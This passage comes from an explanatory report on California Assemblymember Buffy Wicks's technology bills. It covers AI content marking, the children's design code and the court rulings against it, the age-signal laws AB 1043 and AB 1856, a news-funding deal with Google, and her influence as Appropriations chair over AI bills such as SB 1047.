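|---|---|---|
| AI companies covered | Any size, if the system can produce realistic content | Any size, if the system is publicly accessible in California |
| Marks on AI content | "Difficult to remove" | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where technically feasible |
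| Testing of marks | Before releasing a new marking method, with results sent to the state | Not required |
| Large platforms | Label marked AI content, and label unmarked content "unknown provenance" | From 2027, show standard provenance data from AI systems and cameras, and do not knowingly remove it |
| Model-hosting sites | Offer only systems that allow marking | From 2027, restrictions on systems that do not mark their output |
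| Cameras and phones | Optional marking on new devices from July 2026 | Marking from 2028 |
| Usual maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation, or $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Enforcement | Department of Technology | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels |

The platform and camera rules have not started, so it is too early to judge them. For AI companies, Becker's office predicted that content would "increasingly carry" provenance information, but its announcement did not include a count of how many companies were complying. Marks on AI images do not prove that the law is working, because some companies were already adding them. OpenAI, for example, put C2PA metadata in images from its GPT-4o model in March 2025, more than a year before California required it. Better evidence would come from companies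 that marked nothing before August 2026 and from the small developers that SB 1000 brought under the law at the end of September.

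## Wicks's other technology bills and her power over AI legislation

Wicks usually presents technology regulation as guardrails. When one of her online safety bills passed the Assembly in June 2025, her office's *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025) quoted her as saying that "California's children are growing up in an online world with no guardrails". She also appeals to companies, promising "consistency for businesses looking to innovate responsibly" in her statement to legislators on the same bill, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1043* (2025). Her other technology bills have had mixed results, and since late 2023 she has also helped decide which of her colleagues' AI bills survive.

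### The children's design code

Wicks's AB 2273, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, followed a similar code in the United Kingdom. Earlier laws let a website treat every user as an adult unless it actually knew that someone was a child. AB 2273 instead required any sizeable business to make its service safe for people under 18 if they were likely to use it. The law covered games and shops as well as social networks.

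The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2246* (2026) sets out the act's main duties. Before launching a new feature, a company had to assess whether the feature could expose children to harmful content or contacts, and whether tools such as autoplay and notifications kept them online longer. It then had to write a plan to reduce the risks. Companies also had to estimate users' ages or give everyone children's privacy protections. Privacy settings had to be high by default, and companies could not collect a child's precise location unless the service strictly needed it. Intentional violations carried penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child.

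Nobody in either house voted against the bill. But NetChoice, the trade group that later opposed AB 3211, sued before the act took effect, and a federal district court blocked the whole act in 2023.

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that the risk assessments probably violated the First Amendment, because they required companies to give opinions on which content might harm children, and the government can rarely compel such speech. The judges applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that no less restrictive measure would work. They noted that "potentially harmful" content could include news about school shootings, mental health support groups and teenagers' own posts about grief. California had not shown why parent-controlled content filters would be inadequate.

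The rest of the act went back to the district court, which blocked it again in 2025. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed part of that decision. To strike down a law in all its applications, a challenger must show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. NetChoice had offered evidence only about social media companies, although the act also covered businesses such as ride-hailing and ticketing. The judges therefore let the definition of covered services take effect while the case continued. They also let the age estimation requirement take effect, because a company could avoid it by giving all users the protections meant for children.

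They kept the block on several limits on using children's data, this time because the wording was too vague. The act banned uses that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, which could mean anything from financial exploitation to hurt feelings. It also allowed exceptions in the "best interests" of children. Family judges apply that standard to one child at a time, and a company cannot easily apply it to millions.

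#### The replacement

Wicks responded with AB 2246, which began as a placeholder about cannabis products. LegiScan's *CA AB2246* (2026) lists her first among its six Democratic sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, misnumbers it as "AB 226".

AB 2246 repeals the 2022 act and re-enacts most of it without the risk assessments or the phrases that the court found vague. TechNet, the CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that Wicks should wait for the courts to finish. They also warned that an early version would create two similar but conflicting laws because it left the old act in place, a problem that the repeal solved.

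Their other main objection was to a ban on profiling children by default. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246* (2026), they argued that platforms use profiles to keep harmful posts away from teenagers, so a ban could expose teenagers to more of them. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), allows profiling if a company has appropriate safeguards and needs the profiling to provide the service or to improve a child's safety, privacy or education.

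In other ways the bill became tougher as it moved through the Legislature. The June version banned uses of personal information that would cause an average child significant distress. The final version instead requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent several kinds of harm, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". It lets children cancel contracts they entered because of a design feature. Public prosecutors, as well as the attorney general, can sue, and the maximum penalties are double those of the 2022 act.

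Judges are used to deciding what is reasonable and foreseeable, so the new duty may survive a vagueness challenge better than "best interests" did. The First Amendment risk is harder to assess. Under the law, companies need not monitor or remove other people's posts, but NetChoice could still argue that making a feed less distressing requires changing what it shows.

### Age signals

Wicks's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, has a parent enter a child's age once, when setting up a phone or computer, so that companies can tell which users are children and treat them differently. The bill tries to avoid the problems with asking users for a birth date, which is easy to fake, or for a passport or face scan, which creates a store of sensitive data.

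From January 2027, when a parent sets up a tablet for a 12-year-old, the operating system must ask for the child's age or birth date and place the child in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When the child downloads and opens a game, its developer must request the bracket, and the law then treats the developer as knowing that the player is under 13. This matters because California's privacy law requires a parent's consent before a business sells a young child's data, but only if the business actually knows the child's age.

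The system doesn't check whether the parent told the truth, so a child who sets up the tablet alone can claim to be an adult, as on any website that asks for a birth date. AB 1043 will therefore work best for families where a parent controls the device.

The first version of AB 1043 required device makers with their own app stores to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 downloaded anything, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043*. That version also required developers to offer parental controls. Senate amendments in September 2025 removed both requirements. Wicks had also dropped websites from the bill because of technical and policy problems.

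Four days after the final amendments, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025) announced that Google and Meta backed the bill. Common Sense Media, the parent organisation of the group Wicks once worked for, also supported it. Meta had an interest in a system that made operating systems and app stores responsible for collecting ages. It had also supported laws in Texas, Utah and Louisiana that required age verification in app stores, according to Pluribus News' *Google, Meta back California's Digital Age Assurance Act* (2025). Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed an earlier version as too rigid for device makers and app stores.

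Newsom signed AB 1043 in October 2025 but asked legislators to deal with complaints from streaming services and game developers. Families often share one streaming account across several devices, so the age attached to a television or tablet may not match the person watching.

#### AB 1856 and the fight over websites

AB 1856, Wicks's follow-up bill, addressed this by letting age information from a parent override the device's signal. For example, a streaming service must rely on the profile a parent has created for a nine-year-old. The Motion Picture Association also wanted developers to be able to block minors instead of complying with the act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) rejected this idea because it would have let any developer who disliked the rules shut children out of useful services.

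Wicks also used AB 1856 to bring websites back into the age-signal system. Under the April amendments, browsers would have passed the signal to websites that other laws required to verify users' ages. TechNet objected to extending an untested system.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, made a broader case against both laws in a May letter, *A.B. 1856* (2026). It argued that age gates discourage adults as well as children from reading and speaking freely, and that people who fear retaliation need to remain anonymous. EFF conceded that neither measure required companies to verify ages, but predicted that the threat of fines would push them to do so. It also said that open-source operating systems maintained by volunteers often had no user accounts through which to ask for an age. One project had already responded to AB 1043 by blocking everyone in California.

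The open-source objection was strong, and Wicks largely accepted it. The final text exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, change and share it. EFF's prediction about fines is less certain, because operating system providers and app stores that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong age signal, so they have less reason to demand identification.

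EFF (2026) is also partly right that the system could restrict what young people see, but it goes too far in describing AB 1043 itself as requiring operating systems and app stores to block lawful speech. The act requires developers to use the signal to comply with other laws, which can be restrictive. On the day Newsom signed AB 1856, he also signed a ban on addictive feeds for children under 16 (ABC News, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026).

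On July 1, 2026, a Senate committee removed the browser and website requirements from AB 1856. EFF dropped its opposition two weeks later. In *A.B. 1856*, Alajaji (2026) thanked Wicks for working "in good faith" but maintained that AB 1043 was constitutionally suspect. The Assembly approved the final version 69–0, and according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1856* (2026), the governor approved it on September 10.

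Some websites remain covered. Under the final text published by CalMatters (2026), a developer that learns a child's age through its app must also apply that knowledge when the child logs in to its website from the same device.

### Payment for news

Wicks's AB 886, the California Journalism Preservation Act, would have made the largest online platforms pay news publishers for using their work. Publishers would have had to spend most of the money on journalists and other newsroom staff. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2023. Meta threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram in California, and in April 2024 Google tested removing links to California news sites for a small share of users.

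In August 2024 Wicks dropped the bill in return for an agreement with Google, described as worth nearly $250 million over five years. The main part was a fund for newsrooms, to which the state would contribute $70 million and Google $55 million. The rest included Google's existing journalism programmes and a "National AI Innovation Accelerator" to help organisations in journalism and other fields experiment with AI.

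The Media Guild of the West, a union representing journalists, condemned the agreement as a secretive deal with a company that had damaged the news business. The AI money was also an odd fit, since many journalists feared AI would replace them. Wicks defended the agreement as the start of a wider commitment to local news.

Google got good terms, contributing an average of $11 million a year to the fund. In Canada, which has about as many people as California, Google agreed in 2023 to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year after Parliament passed a law requiring platforms to bargain with them. But AB 886 might have produced no money if Google had removed news links or had the law struck down in court.

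The fund shrank in 2025, when Newsom cut the state's first contribution from $30 million to $10 million because of a budget shortfall, and Google agreed to put in $10 million instead of $15 million. These amounts are commitments, so they do not show how much newsrooms have since received or whether anyone has built the accelerator.

### The Appropriations chair

As chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Wicks presides over the hearings that decide whether bills on the suspense file advance. The committee can hold a bill without explaining why, which makes the chair powerful but her influence hard to measure. The Speaker appoints the chair, so a decision Wicks announces may reflect the wishes of the Assembly's leaders, a deal with the bill's author or her own judgement.

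The best-known AI bill to come before her was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Her committee passed it on August 15, 2024, with large amendments:

- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
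- The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties for unsafe practices before a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat.
- The bill no longer created a new state agency to oversee advanced models.
- False statements about safety would no longer expose developers to prosecution for perjury.

Wiener announced these changes himself and said they responded to concerns from the AI industry, including Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of what Wicks wanted. The Assembly passed the amended bill, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

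People can also mistakenly blame or credit Wicks's committee for decisions made by its Senate counterpart. In 2024, for example, the Senate committee narrowed AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by AI systems, to cover only employment, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then withdrew it.

In August 2025, the two committees ruled on more than 30 bills about technology and AI. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* describes many of the outcomes but often does not name the committee responsible. By late August, each committee is mostly handling bills that started in the other house, so Wicks's committee had the Senate bills. It delayed SB 833, which would have required human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure such as dams. It also removed a process for workers to appeal AI-assisted decisions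 from SB 7, a bill on AI in the workplace.

Bauer-Kahan's bill to make data centres disclose their energy use also failed that day, but it was an Assembly bill and so was before the Senate committee. The same committee had a bill to make AI auditors register with the state. Legislators postponed that bill on the suspense file until 2026, when it became law.

Wicks's role in her own bills is easier to see. She voted for AB 1043 when her committee approved it 11–0. In May 2026, the committee heard AB 1856 and AB 2246 within a week. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2246* (2026) lists her as both the bill's author and the committee's chair. The wide support for these bills suggests they did not need special treatment, but other legislators may hesitate to oppose a colleague who will soon help decide what happens to their own bills.

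### Do her bills always shrink?

AB 3211, AB 1043 and AB 1856 followed a similar course. Wicks proposed a broad system, opponents identified the parts that would be hardest to carry out, and she removed enough of those parts to win over some opponents. EFF's civil liberties objections also helped to narrow AB 1856, so the process did not always favour the technology industry.

Wicks's other technology bills fit this pattern of narrowing less well. AB 2273 became law with most of its breadth intact, and judges narrowed it afterward. AB 2246 gained new duties and more enforcers before it reached the governor. With AB 886, Wicks gave up regulation altogether in exchange for money. Other legislators' bills were also narrowed, including SB 1047 and AB 2930.

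Her habit of returning to proposals she has dropped is more distinctive. After AB 3211 died, she called it "model policy for the rest of the nation" and said she would try again, which led to AB 853. In 2025 she removed websites from AB 1043, intending to deal with them later, and the next year she put them into AB 1856. They were removed again in July 2026, but she may return to the idea.
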